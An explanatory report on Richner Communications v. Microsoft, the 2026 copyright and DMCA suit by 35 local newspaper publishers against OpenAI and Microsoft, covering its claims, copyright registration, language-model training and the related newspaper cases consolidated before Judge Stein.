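# The copyright suit by publishers of nearly 400 US newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft

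## What is this lawsuit, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

*Richner Communications, Inc. et al. v. Microsoft Corporation et al.* is a copyright lawsuit over the use of local journalism to build AI chatbots. Thirty-five newspaper companies filed it on 24 June 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. The defendants are Microsoft and the ten legal entities that make up OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and runs its own assistant, Copilot, on OpenAI's models. The same court is already handling the consolidated OpenAI litigation, a group of earlier copyright cases against the company.

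Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), the 55-page document that opened the case, alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft copied hundreds of thousands of the publishers' articles without asking permission or paying. The publishers say the companies used automated programs to crawl the newspapers' websites, including pages behind paywalls, and copied the articles onto their own servers. The companies' systems then allegedly removed the copyright management information (CMI), meaning the titles, bylines, copyright notices and terms of use that identify an article and its owner. The publishers say the companies trained their language models on the stripped text, and that the models memorized it and have "likely" repeated it to users, word for word or nearly so.

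The publishers make three claims based on this account. Only the five publishers suing over registered copyrights bring the first two, which are for direct and vicarious copyright infringement. All 35 bring the third, against OpenAI alone, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which forbids the knowing removal of CMI. Copying an article and removing its byline are separate wrongs with separate legal tests, so a publisher could win on one and lose on the other. *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*, an early Courthouse News report, blurred this distinction by describing three counts of infringement.

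### The publishers, their lawyers and OpenAI's answer

Together the publishers run nearly 400 outlets in 33 states. The largest employer among them is The Ogden Newspapers of Wheeling, West Virginia, a family company since 1890, with about 1,400 employees and papers in 17 states. CherryRoad Media has the most outlets of any publisher that gives a count, about 102 across 19 states, and has about 300 employees. Richner Communications, for which the case is named, employs about 150 people and publishes the *Long Island Herald* in 24 editions. Other publishers are much smaller. The owner of *The Rye Record*, in the suburbs north of New York City, has three employees. The *Mountain Home News* in Idaho has six, and a circulation of 1,170.

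Some of these papers are very old. The *Daily Hampshire Gazette* in Massachusetts, for example, traces its history to 1786. Several of the papers have won Pulitzer Prizes. The 35 plaintiffs have somewhat fewer than 35 independent owners. Newspapers of New England is the parent of three other plaintiffs, WEHCO Newspapers owns the company behind the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, and five plaintiffs have their headquarters in Cape Girardeau, Missouri.

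Matthew Platkin, the attorney general of New Jersey from 2022 to 2026, represents all the publishers. *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged copyright theft* (Wildstein, 2026) reports that he founded his firm, Platkin LLP, earlier in 2026. National newspapers and well-known authors had sued OpenAI years before, but local and regional papers had not acted together on this scale, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright*.

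Neither company immediately replied to Courthouse News or to TheWrap for its article *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition*. OpenAI had already stated its position in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page about the best known of the earlier cases, which describes its models as "trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use". PYMNTS reported that when *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* later brought a similar suit, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Reuters much the same answer and did not address the newspapers' individual allegations. Microsoft sounded more conciliatory, saying it was surprised by that suit and open to discussion.

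OpenAI's defense against the infringement claims depends mostly on fair use. Its other point, that the material was "publicly available", has little legal force by itself, because an article that anyone can read for free is still under copyright. The publishers also dispute that description, since they say that the crawlers went behind paywalls.

### What a complaint is

A complaint is the document that starts a civil case. In it, the plaintiff alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke, and says what the court should order. These allegations are not proof. The defendant can file an answer that admits or denies each paragraph, or ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, break no law.

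A judge who decides a motion to dismiss assumes that the factual allegations are true, so a claim that survives has been found legally plausible but has not been tested against evidence. The publishers say that similar claims against the same companies have survived such motions "largely intact". Even if they are right, that shows very little about who copied what. Evidence enters in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents and data. After that, the judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial where the material facts are not in real dispute, or the case may go to a jury, which the publishers have demanded.

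The phrase "upon information and belief" appears throughout the complaint. Lawyers use it for things their clients believe but do not know at first hand. The publishers include it, for instance, when alleging that OpenAI kept using the same text-extraction software after GPT-2, its 2019 model. The phrase is routine and hard to avoid in a case about a company's internal systems, but it shows where the publishers still lack proof.

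Even the complaint's plainer statements need checking. On the third page, the publishers say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the British House of Lords that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". Their own footnote, 36 pages later, cites written evidence that OpenAI submitted to a Lords committee in December 2023. The press release from the publishers' law firm, which ran as InsiderNJ's *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), also says that Altman testified, and Wildstein and The Next Web repeated this. The words are OpenAI's either way. They are not a confession of wilful infringement, as the publishers treat them, because a company can lawfully use copyrighted material if the use is fair.

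The same press release claims that "millions" of articles were stolen, while the complaint alleges hundreds of thousands. The lower figure deserves more trust because a lawyer who signs a complaint, unlike someone who issues a press release, vouches that its factual claims have support or are likely to find it in discovery. The lawyer risks sanctions if they have none.

### What copyright in an article covers

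Copyright in a news article begins when the reporter writes it. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the article, distribute it, display it publicly, and make new works based on it. The newspaper normally owns what its staff reporters write, because US law treats an employer as the author of work employees do as part of their jobs. Freelancers keep their copyright unless they sign it away, and a local paper that prints a wire-service story does not own that story. A publisher can sue for infringement only over the work it owns, which will not be everything on its website.

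Copyright protects expression but not facts. Suppose a reporter sits through a school board meeting and writes that the board voted 5 to 2 to close an elementary school. Anyone may report the vote and the margin, but others need permission or a legal defence to copy the reporter's sentences or original selection and arrangement of the material. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that the labour of gathering facts does not create a copyright in them. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), it ruled against a magazine that had copied at least 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, even though the magazine was free to report the facts in the book.

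The distinction between facts and wording weakens the publishers' most sympathetic argument. Platkin has argued publicly that local reporters cover council meetings and investigate local crime, and that AI systems do not. That is true, and this reporting is the expensive part of journalism, but copyright does not protect the facts it uncovers. OpenAI has made that argument in the *New York Times* case, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The argument is strongest for a chatbot answer that restates the news in new words. It is weaker for the earlier step of copying whole articles onto a server, because a whole article includes the reporter's wording as well as the facts.

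### Infringement and fair use

Direct infringement means doing an act that the law reserves to the copyright owner. Intent is not part of the test, although wilful infringement can raise the damages. The publishers allege direct infringement at several separate points:

- building training datasets that contain their articles;
- storing and processing those datasets on Microsoft's supercomputing platform;
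- storing and reproducing the trained models, on the theory that a model that has memorized an article is itself a copy;
- delivering copies or derivative versions to users, OpenAI through ChatGPT and Microsoft through Copilot.

The separation matters because the court could rule differently on each act. For example, it might excuse the copying done for training and still find that an answer that repeats a newspaper's text verbatim infringes.

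Vicarious infringement is liability for someone else's infringement. The plaintiff has to show that another party infringed directly, that the defendant had the right and ability to control that party's conduct, and that the defendant profited from it. The standard example is *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), decided by the federal appeals court in New York, whose rulings bind the Manhattan court. The appeals court held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records that an outside operator sold inside its shops, because the chain could police the operator and took a share of the sales. The chain did not need to know about the bootlegs to be liable. The publishers argue that Microsoft is similarly liable because it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, could have stopped the copying, and made money from the result. They bring the same claim against several OpenAI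 entities for the conduct of others in the group.

Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and the defendant has to prove it. The court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect of the use on the market for the original.

### How a language model learns from text

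A large language model is the program that generates the answers in ChatGPT and Copilot. Its developers start by collecting a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Web pages also contain menus, advertisements and footers, so developers usually run software that keeps the main text and discards the rest. The publishers' claim over copyright management information (CMI) concerns this step, which can remove bylines and copyright notices because they often sit outside the main text.

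Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 600-word article is roughly 800 tokens. Each token has a number, because the model works only with numbers. The publishers also count tokens to measure how much of their writing appears in known datasets.

The publishers describe the model as predicting "masked or missing tokens"; in OpenAI's GPT models, the missing token is the next one. During training, the model receives a stretch of text, such as "The council voted to approve the", and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then checks which token came next in the article. If it was "budget" and the model had given it a probability of 10 percent, the program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that "budget" would get a slightly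 higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 2.3 at 10 percent, about 0.7 at 50 percent, and zero at 100 percent. Training reduces the average error over billions of predictions.

The first round of training produces a very large set of parameters, 1.5 billion in GPT-2 and 175 billion in its 2020 successor, GPT-3. The parameters mostly hold general patterns, such as how sentences are structured and which facts tend to go together, and the model does not store articles as separate files. But the most efficient way to predict a passage that appears many times in the training data is to memorize it, and with the right prompt a model can then produce the passage nearly verbatim. The two sides dispute whether parameters that can yield an article count as a "copy" of it in the legal sense.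 Developers usually follow the first round with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or human feedback to shape how the model answers.

Retrieval is separate from training. When a user asks about last night's council vote, the system can search the web, fetch a newspaper's page and pass its text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This morning's story could therefore appear in a chatbot's reply even if the newspaper's archive was never in a training dataset. The publishers complain about both training and retrieval, and retrieval involves new copying each time the system fetches a page.

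## Which publishers bring which claims, and why do most bring only one?

Richner Communications and 34 other publishers brought the suit, but only five of the 35 sue over registered copyrights. The other 30 therefore bring only one claim, against OpenAI alone, over the removal of copyright management information (CMI).

| Count | Who sues | Whom they sue | Legal basis | Acts alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
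| I. Direct infringement | The five registration publishers | Microsoft and all ten OpenAI entities | Section 501 of the Copyright Act | Building and storing training datasets that contain their articles, reproducing models that memorized the articles, and delivering copies to users |
| II. Vicarious infringement | The same five | Microsoft and seven OpenAI entities | A doctrine made by judges; the complaint cites no section | Controlling, and profiting from, infringement by OpenAI entities |
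| III. Removal of CMI | All 35 publishers | All ten OpenAI entities | Section 1202(b)(1), added by the DMCA | Removing CMI when building datasets, when fetching pages for search answers, and when generating output |

The registration publishers are Arkansas Democrat-Gazette; Concord Publishing House, a Missouri company whose papers include the *Southeast Missourian*; H.S. Gere & Sons, which publishes the *Daily Hampshire Gazette*; The New Mexican, which publishes the *Santa Fe New Mexican*; and Newspapers of New Hampshire, which publishes the *Concord Monitor*. H.S. Gere and Newspapers of New Hampshire have the same parent, so the publishers bringing the infringement claims have at most four independent owners.

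The suit contains two infringement claims, and most of the newspapers are not part of either. Courthouse News and The Next Web both mistakenly counted three.

The five also account for little of the text at issue. A consultant for the publishers' lawyers counted the newspapers' text in C4, a public dataset of web pages from 2019. By that count, about 6 percent of the tokens come from the registration publishers' websites, and more than half come from The Ogden Newspapers, which has no infringement claim. The infringement claims can cover only part of that 6 percent, because the count includes unregistered text from those websites.

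It is unclear exactly which companies face Count II. Its heading names "OpenAI Global PBC", which is not a defendant; the publishers presumably mean OpenAI Group PBC. The count's closing paragraph asserts liability against only five of the seven OpenAI entities in the heading. The publishers could easily fix these problems in an amended complaint.

The publishers leave Microsoft out of Count III, even though in the opening pages they accuse all the defendants of stripping CMI. They may have done so because their detailed account concerns text-extraction software that OpenAI chose and used.

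### Why registration divides the publishers

Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act usually requires the copyright owner of an American work, such as an article, to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement.

The Supreme Court read the condition strictly in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019). Fourth Estate, a news organization, had licensed articles to a website, which cancelled the licence but kept them up. Fourth Estate applied for registration and sued before the Copyright Office had acted. The Court unanimously held that the owner has to wait to sue until the Office registers the work or refuses to. After registration, the owner can also sue over earlier copying, but an owner who registers late loses some of the most valuable remedies.

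The publishers note in their complaint that a DMCA claim does not require copyright registration. That is very likely why all 35 bring the claim over CMI and only five bring the others. Three online news outlets, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, also sued OpenAI under the DMCA in February 2024. Bauder (2024), in *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*, explained that *The New York Times*, as a print publication, could register all its material in bulk, while digital publications could not. The Intercept also sued Microsoft, but Raw Story and AlterNet did not, because they had a news partnership with the company.

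The Copyright Office's group registration lets a publisher register a calendar month of issues of one print newspaper with a single application. In July 2024, five months after the three outlets sued, the Office opened a similar option for news websites, covering a month of updates. Either application cost $95 at the time, or $1,140 a year for one title. A daily paper that registered each issue separately, at the standard fee of $65, would have paid about $23,700 a year.

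Given those numbers, fees alone probably don't explain why 30 of the publishers are not registration publishers. Most of the 30 publish print editions, so they could have used the print option well before 2024. For a paper as small as *The Rye Record*, the monthly paperwork may be as much of a burden as the $1,140 a year in fees. CherryRoad Media, a chain with about 102 outlets, would pay up to $116,000 a year. But size does not explain the pattern well either. Ogden, the largest employer among the publishers, is not a registration publisher. Neither is Newspapers of Massachusetts, although its sister companies H.S. Gere and Newspapers of New Hampshire are. More likely, local papers saw little point in registering because a day-old story about a council meeting rarely had enough resale value to justify a federal lawsuit, at least until AI companies began to copy news in bulk.

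The five can sue only over works they have registered, and registering a print edition covers the articles in that edition. The crawlers copied web pages, so to connect those copies to the print registrations, the publishers allege that the five routinely post their print articles online in substantially the same form, including some from older editions. An article that ran only on a website would need its own registration or to be included in a group registration for the website.

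Freelance work can fall outside a group registration too, because the registration covers an article only if the newspaper owns it outright. This would matter, for example, if *The New York Amsterdam News* registered its issues, because it has about 18 full-time employees and 46 regular freelancers.

Some of the 30 could still join the infringement claims, because the publishers reserve the right to add any publisher's registered works if discovery shows that the defendants copied them. Eagle Urban Media, which publishes the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle*, says it owns registered works but does not list them and is not part of Counts I and II. The publishers do not explain why.

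That reservation has limited effect. The publishers would have to amend the complaint to add a plaintiff to a count, and after a short early window they would need the defendants' consent or the judge's permission. A publisher that has registered no copyrights could apply to register them now and try to add an infringement claim later, but the time limit on infringement suits would still apply. For now, 30 publishers have only the DMCA claim and would be out of the case if it failed.

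### The claims the publishers left out

Earlier suits by news organizations against OpenAI included several claims that this one does not. The publishers have not said why, so the reasons below are inferences, mostly from how courts have treated those claims.

#### Contributory infringement

Contributory infringement is liability for helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. *The New York Times* made two such claims in December 2023, one against Microsoft for contributing to OpenAI's infringement and one against both companies for contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users.

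At that time, the federal courts in New York recognized three theories of liability, according to The New York Times' *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). A defendant could be liable for inducing the infringement, supplying a product tailored to infringement, or knowing about the infringement and materially contributing to it. The newspaper relied on material contribution. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the consolidated OpenAI litigation, let the claims go forward, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025).

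The Supreme Court eliminated the material contribution theory on 25 March 2026, three months before the publishers sued. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies had sued an internet provider because its subscribers were pirating songs, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product knowing the recipient would use it to infringe was enough. The Supreme Court reversed and held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement, according to the text published by FindLaw. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

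SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* gives the vote as 9 to 0, although Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result. The appeals court had already ruled for Cox on vicarious liability. The Supreme Court took up only the contributory infringement claim, so its decision did not change the law on vicarious liability. This may help explain why the publishers plead vicarious but not contributory infringement.

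The timing also suggests that the publishers anticipated the problem. On 11 June, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims* (Clough, 2026) reported that OpenAI had invoked *Cox* against a contributory claim by four news companies. The publishers filed their complaint 13 days later, and the day after that *The New York Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI. *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases, called this unsurprising and noted that the music publisher Concord Music had already dropped its secondary liability claims against Anthropic.

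*The New York Times* tried to save its claim against Microsoft by switching to the two surviving theories. It wanted to allege that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and had supplied it with copyrighted works, including a disproportionate number of the newspaper's own. Judge Stein refused on 6 August, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown good cause "at this late stage of the litigations" (MLex, *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft*, 2026). According to a September brief by Microsoft (2026), he was also concerned that new theories would mean reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent.

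Judge Stein permanently dismissed the contributory claims over users' infringement, according to excerpts in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). By early September, *The New York Times*, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis had no contributory claims left.

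Because the August decision was based on lateness, it would not prevent new plaintiffs from pleading inducement or tailoring at the outset. The publishers allege some of the facts those claims would need, including that Microsoft built and operated a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, designed for training on essentially the entire public internet.

Microsoft has a good answer to the tailoring theory. It argues against book authors in the consolidated litigation that a computer tailored to training is not tailored to infringement, because OpenAI could use the same machine to train on licensed or public-domain text. Inducement looks more promising but requires evidence that Microsoft actively encouraged infringement. *The New York Times* based its proposed allegations on documents and testimony from discovery, which the publishers did not have when they sued.

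#### Circumvention of access controls

The most surprising omission is a circumvention claim, since the publishers accuse the companies of crawling pages behind paywalls. Section 1201(a), another part of the DMCA, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. If DMCA claims need no registration, as the publishers say, all 35 might have been able to bring this claim.

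Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, brought a circumvention claim against OpenAI, alleging that its crawler had ignored the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's websites. These files tell automated crawlers which pages to stay away from. In *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), the judge dismissed the claim in December 2025 on two grounds. First, a robots.txt file does not control access, any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler can load the page without a password or any other special step. Second, circumvention requires disabling a barrier, such as by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer, and ignoring a request does not do that. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) described this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

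The ruling does not settle whether paywalls, which Ziff Davis mostly did not use, count as access controls. If a website withholds an article until the reader logs in, the reader needs information or a process that the owner has authorized, which is close to the law's definition of an effective access control. In a 2007 Pennsylvania case, a robots.txt file did count as an access control, but Stein distinguished that case because the file had actually prevented people from viewing an archived website.

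The publishers might therefore have had a better claim than Ziff Davis if they could show how the crawlers got past the paywalls, but their complaint does not describe this. Some paywalls are also easy to get past, because the site sends the whole article to the browser and only covers it with a subscription notice, or because it lets search engines' crawlers in. The publishers also say that much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. If OpenAI took an article from that archive, it may not have bypassed the newspaper's paywall itself.

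#### Distribution without CMI

In the same decision, Judge Stein did let Ziff Davis proceed with a claim under section 1202(b)(3), which forbids distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed its CMI without permission. The publishers mention the rule in their complaint but base Count III only on removal.

The publishers that bring only one claim may have lacked the evidence for others. Ziff Davis had attached examples of what it said were complete copies of its articles without copyright management information (CMI). These came from ChatGPT's answers and from a sample of training data that OpenAI had published. The newspaper publishers offer no ChatGPT output that reproduces their own articles.

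#### Trademark dilution

Trademark dilution law protects famous names from uses that blur or tarnish them. Ziff Davis, for instance, complained that ChatGPT attributed inaccurate content to its publications. To win under federal law, a plaintiff must show that the general public across the United States widely recognizes its mark.

Few local newspapers could meet that standard. Ziff Davis relied on seven marks, but only its claim for Mashable survived OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The claims for CNET, PCMag and four others failed because Ziff Davis had described popular brands without showing that the marks were famous. Those six brands' websites each averaged between 3.2 million and 23.9 million visitors a month, while the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reports just over 700,000. The better-known plaintiffs, *The New York Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, all dropped their active dilution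 claims in the summer of 2026.

#### Unfair competition and unjust enrichment

State-law claims would have been useful to the 30 publishers without an infringement claim, because such claims do not depend on federal registration. But Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and protects a right equivalent to copyright. A claim survives if it requires proof of something that an infringement claim does not.

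Judge Stein dismissed the news organizations' unfair competition claims in April 2025, Loeb & Loeb reported. That December he dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment, which alleged that OpenAI had profited unfairly from its articles. Ziff Davis argued that it objected to OpenAI's "use" of the articles, not their reproduction. Stein replied that a claim over unauthorized use of copyrighted works was in substance a copyright claim.

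New York law allows a narrow claim for "hot news", meaning time-sensitive facts that one business gathers at its own expense and a direct competitor takes for free. The federal appeals court in New York said in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997) that such a claim can survive preemption, although the basketball league lost that case. The claim protects facts, which copyright does not, so it would suit a newspaper whose report on a council meeting appears in a chatbot's answer the same morning. It would be much less useful for articles that OpenAI copied into a training dataset years after they ran.

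## How does the suit relate to earlier newspaper suits, and where does it stand?

The publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft two and a half years after *The New York Times* did. By then five news organizations were much further along in court, and Judge Sidney Stein was putting newer suits on hold until he had ruled on the older ones. Five days after the publishers filed, a judge asked them why their case should not also be put on hold.

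### The suits that came first

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Its lawyers complained of copying and also said that ChatGPT sometimes credited the newspaper with things it had never reported (Michigan Public, 2023). The newspaper's claims cover 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

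In February 2024, Raw Story and AlterNet filed one suit and The Intercept filed another, both limited to the removal of copyright management information (CMI). Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the Raw Story case that November because the outlets had not shown a concrete injury of a kind that American courts traditionally recognize, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains. Raw Story and AlterNet later asked Stein to reconsider. The Intercept's case, which went to a different judge, survived. In their complaint, Richner Communications and the other publishers list Raw Story's suit among the "substantially identical" ones, but the CMI claim dismissed in that suit is the only claim that 30 of them bring.

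The New York *Daily News* and seven other papers, including the *Chicago Tribune* and *The Denver Post*, sued on 30 April 2024. All eight were owned by subsidiaries of Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund. *The New York Times* had tried for months to negotiate a deal before suing, but the Alden papers sued without trying to negotiate first, according to Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024). They hired one of the two law firms already working for *The New York Times*.

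The Center for Investigative Reporting, the non-profit behind *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, followed with its own suit in June 2024. When the plaintiffs suing OpenAI and Microsoft debated combining their cases that autumn, the center warned of rushed discovery and of "forcing too many cooks into the same kitchen", according to Law360's *In OpenAI Copyright Case, Court Told, 'Too Many Cooks'* (2024).

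On 24 April 2025, Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, but not Microsoft, over more than 45 digital publications. It filed in Delaware (*Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement*, 2025), and the case later moved to Manhattan.

In late 2025, nine more publishers, led by California Newspapers Partnership, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. MediaPost's *Nine Publishers Sue OpenAI And Microsoft For Alleged Copyright Violations* put the amount at stake at more than $10 billion. The nine include the publishers of the *Hartford Courant*, *The Morning Call* of Allentown and *The Virginian-Pilot* of Norfolk. These are sister papers of the *Daily News*, so the suit came largely from an owner that had already sued. *U.S. News & World Report* had brought its own suit by that December.

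### The suits that followed

*The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 4 September 2026. Like the publishers in this suit, they say the companies took articles from behind paywalls, according to OECD's *Seattle Times and Newsday Sue OpenAI and Microsoft for Copyright Infringement* (2026). Publishers had by then brought more than a dozen cases against OpenAI, including suits by the how-to website wikiHow and the Argentine company Editorial Perfil, according to Abu-Fadel's *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026).

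USA Today Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett, and 13 affiliated companies sued OpenAI on 8 October. The suit covers 19 publications, including the Louisville *Courier Journal* (Goodman and Sonka, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*, 2026). Like the local publishers, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of their articles. They also allege that GPT-5.6, a recent model, reproduces their work (PayAuthors, *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI*, 2026). The local publishers make no such allegation about a current model and rely instead on tests that other news organizations ran on older versions of ChatGPT.

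The law professor Edward Lee, who runs the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, noted that USA Today Co. brings the same three claims that remain in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. These are most likely direct infringement, vicarious infringement and removal of copyright management information, since the newspaper's other claims are no longer in the case. If so, the three claims, which the local publishers also bring, are now the standard ones.

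Two newspaper companies sued in Mississippi instead of New York. Emmerich Newspapers' case is being transferred to Judge Stein, while Boone Newsmedia's was still in Mississippi when Lee last reported on it.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Sued | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | *The New York Times* | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment motions pending |
| February 2024 | Raw Story and AlterNet | OpenAI | Dismissed in November 2024; the outlets sought reconsideration |
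| February 2024 | The Intercept | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment motions pending |
| 30 April 2024 | *Daily News* and seven other papers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment motions pending |
| June 2024 | Center for Investigative Reporting | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment motions pending |
| 24 April 2025 | Ziff Davis | OpenAI | Summary judgment motions pending; claims over newer models on hold |
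| Late 2025 | California Newspapers Partnership and eight others | OpenAI, Microsoft | On hold by agreement |
| By December 2025 | *U.S. News & World Report* | OpenAI, Microsoft | On hold by agreement |
| 24 June 2026 | Richner Communications and 34 others | OpenAI, Microsoft | Judge asked why the case should not go on hold; outcome unclear |
| 4 September 2026 | *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* | OpenAI, Microsoft | No ruling reported |
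| 8 October 2026 | USA Today Co. and 13 affiliates | OpenAI | No ruling reported |
| By November 2026 | Emmerich Newspapers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Conditionally transferred from Mississippi |

### What the publishers took from the *Daily News* complaint

This suit is modelled most closely on the one by the *Daily News* group. Both groups of publishers present their suits as a defence of local journalism, and parts of the newer complaint follow the Daily News group's *Complaint* (2024) closely, sometimes word for word. Both argue that OpenAI and Microsoft protect their own software with licences and paywalls while taking newspapers' work without permission. Both also cite OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and Morgan Stanley as ties to New York.

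Lawyers often reuse earlier complaints, and the publishers had good reason to do so, because Stein had already let much of the *Daily News* case go forward. But they also copied some mistakes. Both their complaint and the *Daily News* one describe OpenAI's written evidence to the House of Lords as testimony by Sam Altman, an error that dates back to at least April 2024.

Another sentence borrowed from the earlier complaint is out of date. Both complaints say Microsoft will receive 75 percent of the profits of OpenAI Global, one of the OpenAI entities, until it recoups its investment, and will then own 49 percent of that company. But OpenAI announced a new corporate structure in October 2025, and near the end of their complaint the publishers put Microsoft's stake in the business at about 27 percent. The outdated terms don't affect whether anyone infringed a copyright, but they could matter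 a little to the vicarious infringement claim against Microsoft, which depends partly on how Microsoft profits from OpenAI.

The biggest difference between the two cases is copyright registration. The eight papers in the *Daily News* group together listed at least 73,000 registered copyrights in their issues, with totals ranging from more than 5,000 for *The Denver Post* to more than 16,000 for the *Chicago Tribune*. Only five of the 35 publishers in the new suit are suing over registered works.

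The *Daily News* group also alleged that ChatGPT and Copilot gave users verbatim text from its paywalled sites and attributed false reports to its papers. The new complaint doesn't allege false attribution, and it relies on the earlier plaintiffs' tests when it discusses verbatim answers. These differences help explain why the new complaint is 55 pages long and the earlier one 98.

Some of the new material reflects only the passage of time. The *Daily News* group sued eight OpenAI entities, and the publishers added two from the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation may not be a separate defendant, because the publishers also sue OpenAI, Inc., and quote OpenAI's statement that the Foundation is that entity's new name.

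The more important change is that the new plaintiffs are mostly independent owners of small dailies and weeklies, many of whom could hardly afford a case like this alone. Alden's papers, by contrast, serve large cities such as Chicago, Denver and San Jose.

#### Is it the largest action by local newspapers?

The suit is probably the largest of the newspaper suits by number of outlets. It involves nearly 400 newspapers, compared with eight in the *Daily News* case, nine publishers in the California case and 19 publications in USA Today Co.'s. Wildstein called the group a "massive coalition" on the day it sued. But the publishers do not call their suit the largest in the complaint, and it is not especially big by other measures.

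The publishers allege that hundreds of thousands of articles were copied, while the *Daily News* group alleged millions. By OpenAI's count, the five news plaintiffs whose cases are furthest along claim more than 10.8 million works between them. The publishers do not specify an amount in damages.

### Why one judge has these cases

Federal law allows the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of seven federal judges, to transfer lawsuits from different parts of the country to a single court. The cases must share questions of fact, and the transfer must be convenient for the parties and witnesses and make the litigation fairer and more efficient. The transferred cases form a multidistrict litigation, or MDL.

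By early 2025, OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in two courts, eight in Manhattan and four in northern California. Some came from news organizations, others from book authors, and one from a YouTube creator. OpenAI asked the panel to send them all to California, while Microsoft was content with either court. Almost all the plaintiffs opposed combining the cases, arguing that their claims were too different and that some cases were too far along.

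The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation agreed with OpenAI that the cases should be combined, but not on where to put them. In its *Transfer Order* (2025), issued on 3 April, the panel reasoned that every case would require evidence about how OpenAI and Microsoft had trained their models. Petabytes of training data had already been handed over (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Lawyers had questioned only four witnesses under oath and expected to question at least 40 more in the class actions alone, and they could not agree on how to avoid questioning the same people repeatedly. A single judge could settle such disputes once and avoid inconsistent rulings.

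The panel chose Manhattan because most of the cases were already there. Stein was handling six of those eight, and he and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, knew the litigation well.

In this kind of consolidation, unlike a class action, each plaintiff keeps its own claims, and the judge can treat groups of plaintiffs differently. Stein can decide what evidence the parties must exchange, dismiss claims and grant summary judgment, which can end a case. But the panel transferred the cases for pretrial proceedings only. The Supreme Court held in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998) that a case transferred this way must go back to its original court for trial. If Ziff Davis's case reached trial, for example, it would normally return to Delaware.

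Because the publishers filed in Manhattan, their case needs only an assignment to Stein under that court's own rules, not a transfer by the panel, and it could go to trial there. Emmerich Newspapers' case does need a transfer by the panel. For cases that arrive after an MDL has begun, the panel can issue a conditional transfer order, which takes effect unless a party objects within seven days.

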